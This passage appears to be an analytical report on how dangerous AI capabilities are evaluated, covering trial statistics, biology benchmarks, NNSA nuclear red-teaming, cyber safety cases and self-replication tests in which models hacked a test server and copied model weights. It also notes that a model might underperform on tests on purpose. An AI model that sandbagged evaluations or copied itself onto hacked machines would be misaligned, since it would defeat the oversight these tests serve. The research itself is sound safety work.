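Testing for many capabilities increases the number of trials each one needs. If a model sits exactly at the threshold for 20 separate dangers and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20, which raises the number of trials needed for each capability from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on the Simes method.

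None of this determines which p₀ evaluators should choose, and company thresholds such as "significantly help" don't specify a rate. The test also can't detect weak elicitation. If an evaluator runs 3,000 trials with poor tools, the result is precise but applies only to the model with those tools.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful outputs, one unacceptable and one half as large, and calculates how strongly a run with no harmful outputs favours the lower rate. The example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Harmful outputs depend on a model's refusals as well as its abilities, but the same reasoning applies to capabilities.

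If the unacceptable rate is 1%, someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%, which is fairly strong evidence against it. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. If it is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials wouldn't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that current tests are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

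Running more prompts is an inefficient way to strengthen the evidence from a test. A test provides more evidence when its results differ more between safe and unsafe models. Suppose a skilled team would get a harmful result from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that ordinary prompting would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would succeed 90% of the time against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence about whether the model is safe.

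This is a good argument for strong elicitation, because a failure is informative only if the test would probably have found the ability. But the 90% and 10% figures are illustrative. To measure such figures, a team would need to try its methods on models it already knew to be dangerous or safe. Nobody knows this for the most serious harms, so the estimate still depends on expert judgement.

### Gaps and delays in testing

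The statistics so far concern one model at one time. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when tests have to keep up with improving AI systems. It places danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and gives the tests a detection rate r at each level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The analysis leaves out false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

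If a system's true level is y and the danger threshold is y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing altogether is:

exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y* to y

Suppose the threshold is 5, models eventually reach 10, and the detection rate is 0.5 at every level. The integral of the detection rate from 5 to 10 is 2.5, so the chance of missing the crossing is e^(-2.5), or about 8%. If danger rises by one level per step, the tests that detect the crossing do so 1.5 steps late on average. With four times the detection rate, the average delay is half a step.

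Gaps in testing can make a programme much more likely to miss the crossing. If the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had the money to build harder tests, the weaker programme's chance of missing the crossing rises from 8% to about 40%. The stronger programme's chance is still only about 10%, because it tests well between levels 5 and 6. But if the threshold is above the level where the detection rate drops, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, and good tests for lesser dangers barely help.

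Evaluators who put all their effort into severe dangers face a different problem. They badly underestimate the danger while models are still below the threshold, so they get little warning that models are approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level and harder ones.

In another simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back under competition. The estimates are good for a while, which makes the tests look trustworthy, but they fall far behind just past the threshold. Starting late is expensive because evaluators must build the same tests in less time, with fewer past results to guide their choice of which levels to target.

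The numbers are only illustrations. Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and found it hard to infer a detection rate from either. They say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The weakest is probably that capability lies on a single scale, since a model can be advanced at hacking and poor at biology. Their calculation does show that a long list of tests gives little assurance if none covers capability levels near the threshold.

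### Whether anyone can meet these demands

Developers could fairly object that nobody can satisfy all this. No red team can prove that it has thought of every threat, and Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that many of the assumptions "cannot currently be well justified". A requirement that nobody can meet might either amount to a ban on AI development or become a paperwork formality.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers list their assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Developers would also publish the list unless doing so would alert attackers to new threats. Critics can check an explicit assumption more easily than a bare claim that the model is not dangerous. For example, if a developer writes that attackers are unlikely to have better tools than its own testers, a critic can build better tools and run the test again, as Project Naptime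 did with CyberSecEval 2.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which independent experts write a "risk case" against the model and a regulator weighs it against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. This would help catch omissions, which reviewers can easily miss when they read only the developer's side.

According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why they think their results indicate safety, especially for biology and cyberattacks, where the models' scores often look strong. Adding an explanation would take very little work compared with running the tests.

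Barnett and Thiergart also say that regulators could stop development when the justifications are inadequate. Since they think nobody can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous models, this would in effect halt work on the most capable systems. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on accepting that conclusion. Some assumptions will be hard to check even once they are disclosed. For example, a reviewer can refute the claim that a red team has considered every threat by finding one it missed, but finding none doesn't confirm the claim.

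## Benchmarks that stand in for dangerous knowledge

In biology, developers use exam questions more than any other proxy. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can mark, so evaluators can run it cheaply on every new model and compare the scores. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

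### Questions close to the hazard

Questions that tested dangerous knowledge directly would also reveal it to anyone who read them. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote questions about related knowledge. Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question concerns a prerequisite for the hazardous material, a closely related topic, or one component of the material. For example, an expert-level question on virology replaces one about making a biological weapon.

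Experts then removed questions they considered sensitive, two more experts checked each question in biology and chemistry, and lawyers helped check the set against American export controls. The version Li and colleagues published has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The filtering made the benchmark safe to release, but it also made it a less direct measure of the knowledge it is supposed to test.

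Li and colleagues withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from their public set and put them to two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. Both models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, and the scores still matched after the team used a technique called *unlearning* to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. This is some evidence that public questions can stand in for secret ones. But it comes from two fairly small models, and the private questions were also multiple-choice, so it shows only that scores on one multiple-choice test predict scores on another.

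### Three benchmarks compared

Ho and Berg found that three public benchmarks were especially widely used. They liken many of WMDP's questions to a science quiz. LAB-Bench, from the research company FutureHouse, covers general laboratory work, such as interpreting figures and planning procedures. For one part, its designers inserted errors into published procedures and asked models to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

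The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, is about experiments that have gone wrong. The original had 322 questions, many with images, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for science. The test's designers tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching the web, and many depend on practical know-how that people rarely write down. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg consider the VCT by far the most informative of the three.

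Strict marking helps explain why the experts' score is so low. In the current version, each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. Suppose a question has eight statements, and each judgement is independent of the others. An expert who judges each statement correctly 83% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time, while a model that judges each one correctly 93% of the time would do so about 56% of the time. A modest advantage on single statements can therefore produce a large gap in the final score.

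Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download. On the 107 text-only questions in a revised VCT, the best model scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. On a newer SecureBio test about human pathogens, all thirteen scored between 48% and 61%, above the expert reference score of 31%. The comparison did not include the strongest closed models, which may do better.

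| Benchmark | What the questions cover | Expert baseline | Earlier scores | Latest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Textbook-style knowledge near hazardous topics | Ho and Berg took one from later studies | 66% and 76% on biology for two open models (2024) | 59% to 78% on chemistry for thirteen open models (November 2026) |
| LAB-Bench | General laboratory research | FutureHouse's human testers, who could use tools | Well below PhD level at fixing procedures (2024) | Largely saturated (June 2025) |
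| VCT | Troubleshooting virology experiments | Virologists tested in their own specialities, 22.1% | Above the experts (2025) | Up to 56% on the revised text-only questions, against 21% for experts (November 2026) |

The WMDP chemistry scores are lower than one might expect, given that Ho and Berg already considered the benchmark largely saturated in 2025. This may be partly because Reflection AI took the answer letter the model rated most probable, without letting the model reason first.

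### Saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are too close to the maximum to separate better models from worse ones. It stops being useful for ruling out danger well before then, roughly when models reach the level of the experts. The VCT has reached this point. A score of 56% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it can't support the argument that a model knows too little virology to help.

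Models have reached expert level quickly. Righetti's essay on Planned Obsolescence cites results from the British government's AI institute showing that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. The institute then commissioned a harder test whose answers were difficult to find online. By 2024 the leading models matched biology PhD students on it, even though the students had an hour per question and free use of the internet.

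While models scored low on these benchmarks, their scores were fairly good evidence that they lacked dangerous capabilities, since a model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide someone through making one. Li and colleagues made this argument when they released WMDP, but they added that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

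Ho and Berg describe two obstacles that exam questions don't test. One is physical skill, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid without contaminating them, which people learn by practice. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They think sceptics somewhat overstate the first obstacle, since virologists don't seem to rank it far above others. On the second, they note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. Overall, they judge that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could help amateurs build a biological weapon, but didn't rule it out.

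The scores themselves can also mislead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a model may score well because its training data contained material resembling the questions. A low score can mislead if a developer has deliberately lowered it. Unlearning cut Yi-34B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 76% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but Li and colleagues say their technique doesn't stop people from retraining an open model to recover the knowledge. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model that has undergone unlearning than for one that never had the knowledge.

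Saturation has already affected what developers do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger safeguards because it said "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give novices significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, according to MCNAIR's review of the risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's newer tests therefore focus on whether a model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

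Reflection AI was less concerned by scores above the expert level. It judged that Beam would add little biological risk, partly because other open models scored about as well. That argument is fair for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, open models could become much more capable without any one release appearing to add much risk.

### Three tasks for agents, and one physical check

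Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents that could write and run code and use biological software. The three kinds of task were designing DNA fragments for assembly, getting past the screening that suppliers apply to DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. All three correspond to steps on a possible route to acquiring a hazardous DNA sequence.

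For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists who could program and had a doctorate or equivalent experience. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. The group spent 175 hours in total, and results from 9 to 13 people counted for each task.

| Task | Experts' average | Range of models' averages | Models with a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA fragment design | 33% | 70% to 100% | 8 of 8 |
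| Evading order screening | 22% | 39% to 78% | 4 of 8 |
| Programming a robot | 20% | 51% to 100% | 8 of 8 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. For the screening task, this can only apply to the four models that attempted it. Three models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused every time, and a fourth refused in more than 90% of runs. Three of Anthropic's models also refused in over half of the fragment design runs. The researchers left refusals out of the scores. Refusals don't show whether a model could do the task, and a developer could fill in the missing results by testing a version of its model that doesn't refuse.

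The human scores may be too low as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand, whereas the test required the experts to write a program. Some of them made coding mistakes. Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is, but here it may have understated the experts' ability and so made the models look better by comparison.

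In the laboratory part of the study, the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high a supplier's instructions for a standard DNA assembly kit and photographs of a robot's work surface, and asked it to write the robot's program. A person ran the program and passed any error messages back to the model, but did not correct the code. Sequencing confirmed that the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments.

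Evaluators can rarely validate a proxy like this, because the task they care about is usually too dangerous to carry out. Assembling harmless DNA is routine, so Liu and colleagues could compare simulated and real results. The robot succeeded more often in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it received every error message and could fix its mistakes. An evaluator who had relied on the simulation would have underestimated the model.

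With three successes out of three, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. The model tested in the laboratory was not among the eight in the main comparison, and it controlled a different robot from the one in the benchmark. The other two tasks have had no physical check. A realistic check of the screening task would require placing suspicious orders with real suppliers, with their cooperation.

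Parts of ABC-Bench are already close to saturation. When Reflection AI gave thirteen open models three attempts at each of ten fragment designs, eleven models solved every design at least once. The screening task is harder. Beam averaged 28% on it, but scored 52% when Reflection AI counted only its best attempt at each problem, so an average can be well below what a persistent user might get. Reflection AI marked the tasks differently from Liu and colleagues, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

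### The case for much harder tests

Developers have mostly responded to saturation by writing somewhat harder tests. Righetti objects that this could go on until models pass every available test, while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. A model that passes a knowledge test might be unable to fix a failed experiment. Even if it can do that for an expert, a beginner might not know what to ask it. Each objection is reasonable, and answering it requires a new test that takes time to build.

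He would rather start from a test that would convince nearly everyone and work backwards. His example is a novice trial he calls the "gold standard", in which participants would even have to find a suitable procedure, buy the equipment and learn the practical skills by themselves. Experts and officials would agree beforehand what result would justify costly action.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, uses the term *limit evals* for the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision within about a year. In a limit eval for chemical and biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Karnofsky cites a precedent for testing less experienced people, the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore laboratory challenged newly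 qualified physicists to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

Limit evals would also help teams design cheaper tests. A team could design an exam that a model must pass to succeed at the limit eval, and treat failure on the exam as evidence that the model would fail the limit eval too. Evaluators could check this by running both tests on the same models. They would still have to argue that a model that fails the limit eval would fail at the real task, but that is a much smaller inference than going directly from a multiple-choice score to the real task.

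Karnofsky accepts that even a model that passed a test in controlled conditions might not add much to real-world risk. But by then nobody would have a practical way to find out whether it did, so he thinks people should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. This is a rule for deciding under uncertainty, and people who put a high value on releasing models quickly may reject it.

A trial like Righetti's is expensive, and it takes so long that developers could release new models before it ended. The hazard is harder to deal with, because volunteers who complete a task as difficult as making a weapon will have acquired some of the skills for making one, and the records of how they did it will need protection. Karnofsky suggests using a pathogen that cannot spread between people, testing only the hardest steps, and shortening them where possible. Those changes make the trial safer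 and cheaper, but less like the real task.

People could also dispute the trial's result. Righetti himself asks who would count as a non-expert, which virus they should make, and whether a 5% success rate would be frightening enough or it would have to be 50%. Settling those questions in advance would take little effort and would help even if nobody ran the trial. Developers can also act without such a trial, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 when it treated its inability to rule out a danger as enough reason to act.

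### Measuring how close a proxy is

All these tests depend on a judgement about how closely a safe task resembles a dangerous one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring this resemblance. In their example, experts rate each task on 18 qualities, such as how much expertise it needs, how much chemistry it involves and how easily someone could detect it. A formula converts the ratings for two tasks into a similarity score, S.

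Researchers would then collect results on many pairs of tasks. For each pair, they would measure how much AI helps people with the proxy and with its target, and see whether the first predicts the second. From this they could estimate how the chance that a proxy is valid depends on its similarity to the target:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S))

Researchers would estimate β₀ and β₁ from the data. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the formula with made-up values of β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, which give a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 an 88% chance of being valid. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same values would give a proxy with a similarity of zero a 68% chance.

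The standard for validity also needs settling. The paper's main text calls for an R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other task. But the appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which is an R² of only about 0.06, so a proxy could meet that standard and leave about 94% of the variation unexplained. Neither standard seems strict enough to support a claim that a model is safe, though either would be better than no measurement.

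Nobody has yet put the method into practice. Its largest difficulty is that validation requires results on the target task, which don't exist for a real weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest showing that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks that researchers can safely test before extending the conclusion to less similar ones. Even in their example, the target is a written plan for acquiring materials, so the method would compare one written exercise with another. Measuring how quickly predictions get worse as safe tasks become less alike would still be useful, because nobody should trust the predictions for a weapon if they fail even between two harmless laboratory procedures.

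Vaccaro and colleagues also want to predict uplift directly from benchmark scores. They would fit a statistical model to past trials with people, use it to estimate the uplift from each new AI model, and run another trial only if the estimate looked worrying. There is not yet enough data for this. Their survey of public studies contains nine numerical estimates of uplift, from five sources and several tasks. A formula that used four or five benchmarks could fit nine numbers quite well by chance.

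### Testing nuclear knowledge in secret

A company may be unable to judge whether its model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct, because so much of the subject is classified. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the sensitivity of the information makes these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone" to evaluate. NNSA has people who know the answers, and it began testing Claude models for Anthropic in April 2024.

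Axios reported that NNSA's red team began with Claude 3 Sonnet and worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. Red-teaming is more flexible than a benchmark because an expert can follow up on a promising answer, but it produces no score that outsiders can compare across models. Red-teamers may also miss some of the model's knowledge if it refuses to answer.

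Anthropic says that after a year of this testing, it and NNSA began to develop safeguards together. The agency listed signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier that now checks some of Claude's conversations. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the company wrote more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier, and NNSA confirmed whether it had judged them correctly. The 96% accuracy that Anthropic announced measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much Claude knows about building a bomb.

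The public has to take most of the rest on trust, including what the testers asked, what they would have counted as a dangerous answer, how hard they tried to get one, and whether they had a version of Claude without its usual refusals. Warhead assessments are secret too, but JASON and the National Academies have published unclassified reviews of the methods behind them. No comparable review of NNSA's AI testing appears to be public.

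*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that covers what a test measures, how evaluators ran it and how the results affected decisions. NNSA could probably describe its tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge in similar terms without revealing any secrets. For example, it could publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and the version of the model they used, while keeping every question classified.

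## Testing the steps of a dangerous task separately

A model can have extensive knowledge of virology or computer security and still be unable to carry out a long task, which requires many actions in the right order. Evaluators who can't run the whole task can split it into steps, find a safe version of each and test the model on those. The hard part is then inferring how the model would do on the whole task. Testing the steps separately is the closest AI counterpart to the tests that weapons engineers run on detonators and switches.

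### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They break that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for a test result to support it. At each level, they state what else must be true for the smaller claims to support the larger one, and list "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail.

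Goemans and colleagues start with the top claim that the whole system poses no unacceptable risk. They set no numerical limit on that risk because they think nobody can yet reliably check an AI system against one. They then split the risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This works only if the list includes every major domain and risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together.

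Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, so dividing attacks this way covers all of them by definition. But nobody can write a test for a kind of attack nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer instead promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the argument when something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This part of an inability argument therefore relies mostly on the developer's response rather than on the model's inability. It fails if the harm comes faster than the response, if the model is open and can't be recalled, or if the company is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product.

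A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must test at least the easiest risk models. The assumption is that a system that can't help with simple attacks probably can't help with harder ones. This is one of the weaker parts of the argument, because AI models sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer's list of risk models may be incomplete.

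The proxy tasks split the attack into two steps, finding a flaw and exploiting it, each with its own set of exercises. Each exercise hides a short string of text that the model has to retrieve, so a computer can mark it. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. The exercises therefore have to resemble real work, and the developer has to know how non-experts and apprentices score on them without help. Goemans and colleagues warn that a developer might pick exercises its model does badly on, and that scores can interact, so two separate results may not reflect what the model can do with both skills together.

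For the evaluation, the developer chooses whether the exercises are done by a person chatting with the model, an agent working alone, or an agent with a human overseer. Each setup that attackers might plausibly use needs its own test, because a skilled person could build an agent that achieves more than the same person would by chatting.

**Result.** The bottom level is a finding, for example that the model scored no higher than the apprentice baseline. It is valid only if the evaluators made no serious errors and elicited the model's ability as fully as the risk model requires. For sophisticated attackers, evaluators have to keep improving the prompts and tools and training the model further until its performance stops rising. Even then, a government might have better training data from a private collection of software flaws. The model might also underperform on purpose. Goemans and colleagues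 thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024, but that judgement is harder to defend now that models often recognise tests.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities to them. If an argument depended on eight claims, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight were true would be only 66%.

### Milestones and RepliBench

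Loss-of-control research has used component tests more than any other part of the field, mostly to study whether a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running there. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models on tasks related to "self-proliferation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), by Pan, Dai and colleagues, reports that DeepMind chose the tasks to cover the functions a self-proliferating system would need: maintaining a network of AI agents, acquiring resources and self-improvement. In one task the agent had to install a small language model on a rented computer and ask it a simple question.

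Google DeepMind's evaluators divided tasks into milestones and gave credit for each one the agent reached. This credit shows how close an agent came to succeeding, whereas an all-or-nothing test gives zero both to an agent that gets stuck at the start and to one that fails at the last step.

The UK AI Security Institute followed in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of 20 task families in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 families, where passing meant having a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model can meet it with a success rate of only about 7% per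 attempt. A model with a 7% chance at each of four steps would complete the whole chain about once in 40,000 attempts, or about 6% of the time if it had ten tries at each step.

Scores then rose quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were good at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but worse at setting up copies and keeping them running. The institute judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without being noticed.

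Other reviewers agreed about the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time could not combine several such abilities in sequence over a long period. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They judged that RepliBench measured its intended ability reasonably well, but were less confident that it covered the whole ability or that its results would apply outside the laboratory. They counted it as weak evidence against autonomous replication, and Pan and colleagues' study, in which a model copied itself onto a machine it could already use, as weak evidence for it.

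Later models have closed part of that gap. Air and colleagues, from the research group Palisade, asked models to break into a deliberately insecure server and set up a working copy of a language model on it. They divided the task into eight milestones. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. The middle column shows the average share of milestones reached, calculated from the researchers' counts.

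| Model | Released | Milestones reached | Whole chain completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 84% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95% | 81% |

OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who looked only at the milestone column would have seen steady progress and might have missed the abrupt change in the final result.

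These were easy conditions. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the model where to find it. The Claude and GPT models also copied the weights of an openly available model, because they had no access to their own. Air and colleagues think finding suitable, poorly protected servers on the real internet would probably be the main obstacle, and they did not test it.

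### The arithmetic of combination

A model with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of ten independent steps has only a 35% chance of completing the whole task. If it gets a second, independent try at any step it fails, it fails each step only 1% of the time and completes the whole task 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, of the time. So a change that looks minor in a test of a single step can make an unreliable attacker dependable.

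Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same point as a length. If each step succeeds with probability p and one error ruins the task, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds or fails independently, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99%, the task can be about 69 steps long, and at 99.9%, about 693, though those two success rates would look almost identical on a benchmark.

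The second-try calculation assumes that failures happen by chance, but a model that fails because it lacks knowledge will probably fail again. The next table keeps each step's first-try success rate at 90% and varies the share of failures that are permanent.

| Failures that no retry would fix | Whole task, one try per step | Whole task, two tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% |
| Half | 35% | 58% |
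| All | 35% | 35% |

Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which an agent's repeated runs at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A second try is also worth much less if the first has alerted the defenders.

An evaluator who knows only that each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time can conclude only that the whole task succeeds between 0% and 90% of the time. The rate is 90% if the same tenth of attempts fails at every step, and 0% if a different tenth fails at each step. Multiplying the ten rates gives about a third, but this assumes that the steps fail independently.

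### How failure risk changes over a long task

Some researchers have tried to infer how steps combine from how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This pattern would be expected if a task were a series of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

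In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis of constant risk and accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, in which the risk of failure appears to fall as an agent progresses. With Hamilton's typical figures, the same agent would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks, three times as many as under the constant-risk model. An evaluator who had multiplied a constant risk would therefore have underestimated the agent on long tasks, which matter most here.

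Zhao argues that these curves can't settle the question, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose every task has its own constant risk of failure. Runs of the hard tasks tend to fail early, so the remaining runs are mostly of easier tasks, and the average risk seems to drop even though it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Under assumptions that the data can't verify, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models in one release of METR's data. In the next release, the answer depends on where the estimates of human working time came from. It seems that nobody yet knows which formula to use.

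### Why the steps are not independent

The chance of completing the whole task is the product of each step's chance of success, given everything that happened in the steps before it. A component test usually doesn't measure that conditional chance. To test the sixth step alone, for example, evaluators have to prepare the results of the first five, and they will normally prepare them correctly. In a real attempt, the model has to work with its own earlier results, which may contain errors.

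Sinha and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of them was right less than half the time. The researchers then planted mistakes in the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes a model saw there, the more new ones it made, and larger models were no less affected. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this effect, so it may matter less today than it did for the models of a few years ago. Another limitation is that the task involved only addition.

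Some errors occur only when a model combines the steps, so testing each step separately will not reveal them. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering) but failed to join them in the correct order.

One weak step can also keep a model from completing the whole task. In Air and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4 broke into the server in all 36 runs, but transferred the files in only 8 and finished the task in 2. Opus 4.5 was much better at the transfer and mostly failed at the last milestone instead. Opus 4.6 had no serious weak point left. RepliBench had also suggested that the later stages are harder, and this agreement slightly supports component testing, although the weak point lasted only nine months.

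An attempt can also fail between steps. For one openly available model, the researchers used one agent to break in and a second, running on the same model, to do the copying. The first agent gained full control of the server in 64% of runs, but the second agent found the files in only about 40% of those. Later failures came mostly from time limits or from the agent running out of working memory, rather than from a lack of skill.

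Finally, a model may take a route that nobody listed. In a later round of the same experiment, 94% of runs ended in full control of the server, but only 79% completed the login milestone that was supposed to come first, because the flaw in that server let the model skip the login. In other runs, models fetched the files from a public website instead of copying them across, though nobody had suggested doing so. An evaluator who treated either skipped step as necessary would have underestimated the models.

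### The comparison with weapon parts

Weapons scientists also combine test results, but they have more information because designers specify what each part must deliver to the next. Engineers can therefore test a detonator and its firing system separately and still be fairly sure that they will work together. Nobody specifies what an AI agent must pass from one step to the next, and what it passes on differs in every run.

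The archive of nuclear tests also shows how real parts behaved together. AI evaluators can build a partial substitute by running whole chains of steps against harmless targets, as Air and colleagues did, and comparing the results with the component scores. Institutes now also do this on larger simulated networks, but for a biological weapon there are no whole-chain results to compare with the component scores.

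### Whether one failed step is enough

Defenders of component testing can point out that a chain can't succeed more often than its least reliable necessary step, whether or not the steps are independent. If a model completes one necessary step at most 1% of the time, it completes the whole task at most 1% of the time, however good it is at the other steps. Evaluators can therefore rely on one truly necessary step that the model reliably fails, without testing every step or knowing how the steps combine. Goemans and colleagues use this reasoning in their template, which treats a low score on either set of exercises as enough to dismiss the risk model.

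The main objection to testing steps separately is that the results, even if accurate for the model alone, don't account for a person or tool that can do the step the model usually fails. Suppose a model succeeds at each of nine steps 95% of the time and at the tenth only 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task alone is about 3%. If a human accomplice or an ordinary software tool can do the tenth step 95% of the time, the chance rises to about 60%.

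*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the security company Irregular, usually links a single threat to several possible combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. A model poses the risk if it meets the requirements of any one combination, so a failed step rules out only the combinations that include it. For example, obtaining its own weights looks like a necessary step in a model's self-replication. In Air and colleagues' setup, Claude and GPT models could not do this, but they spread another model's weights instead. This wasn't self-replication, but the difference might not matter much to a defender trying to clear a network of AI agents.

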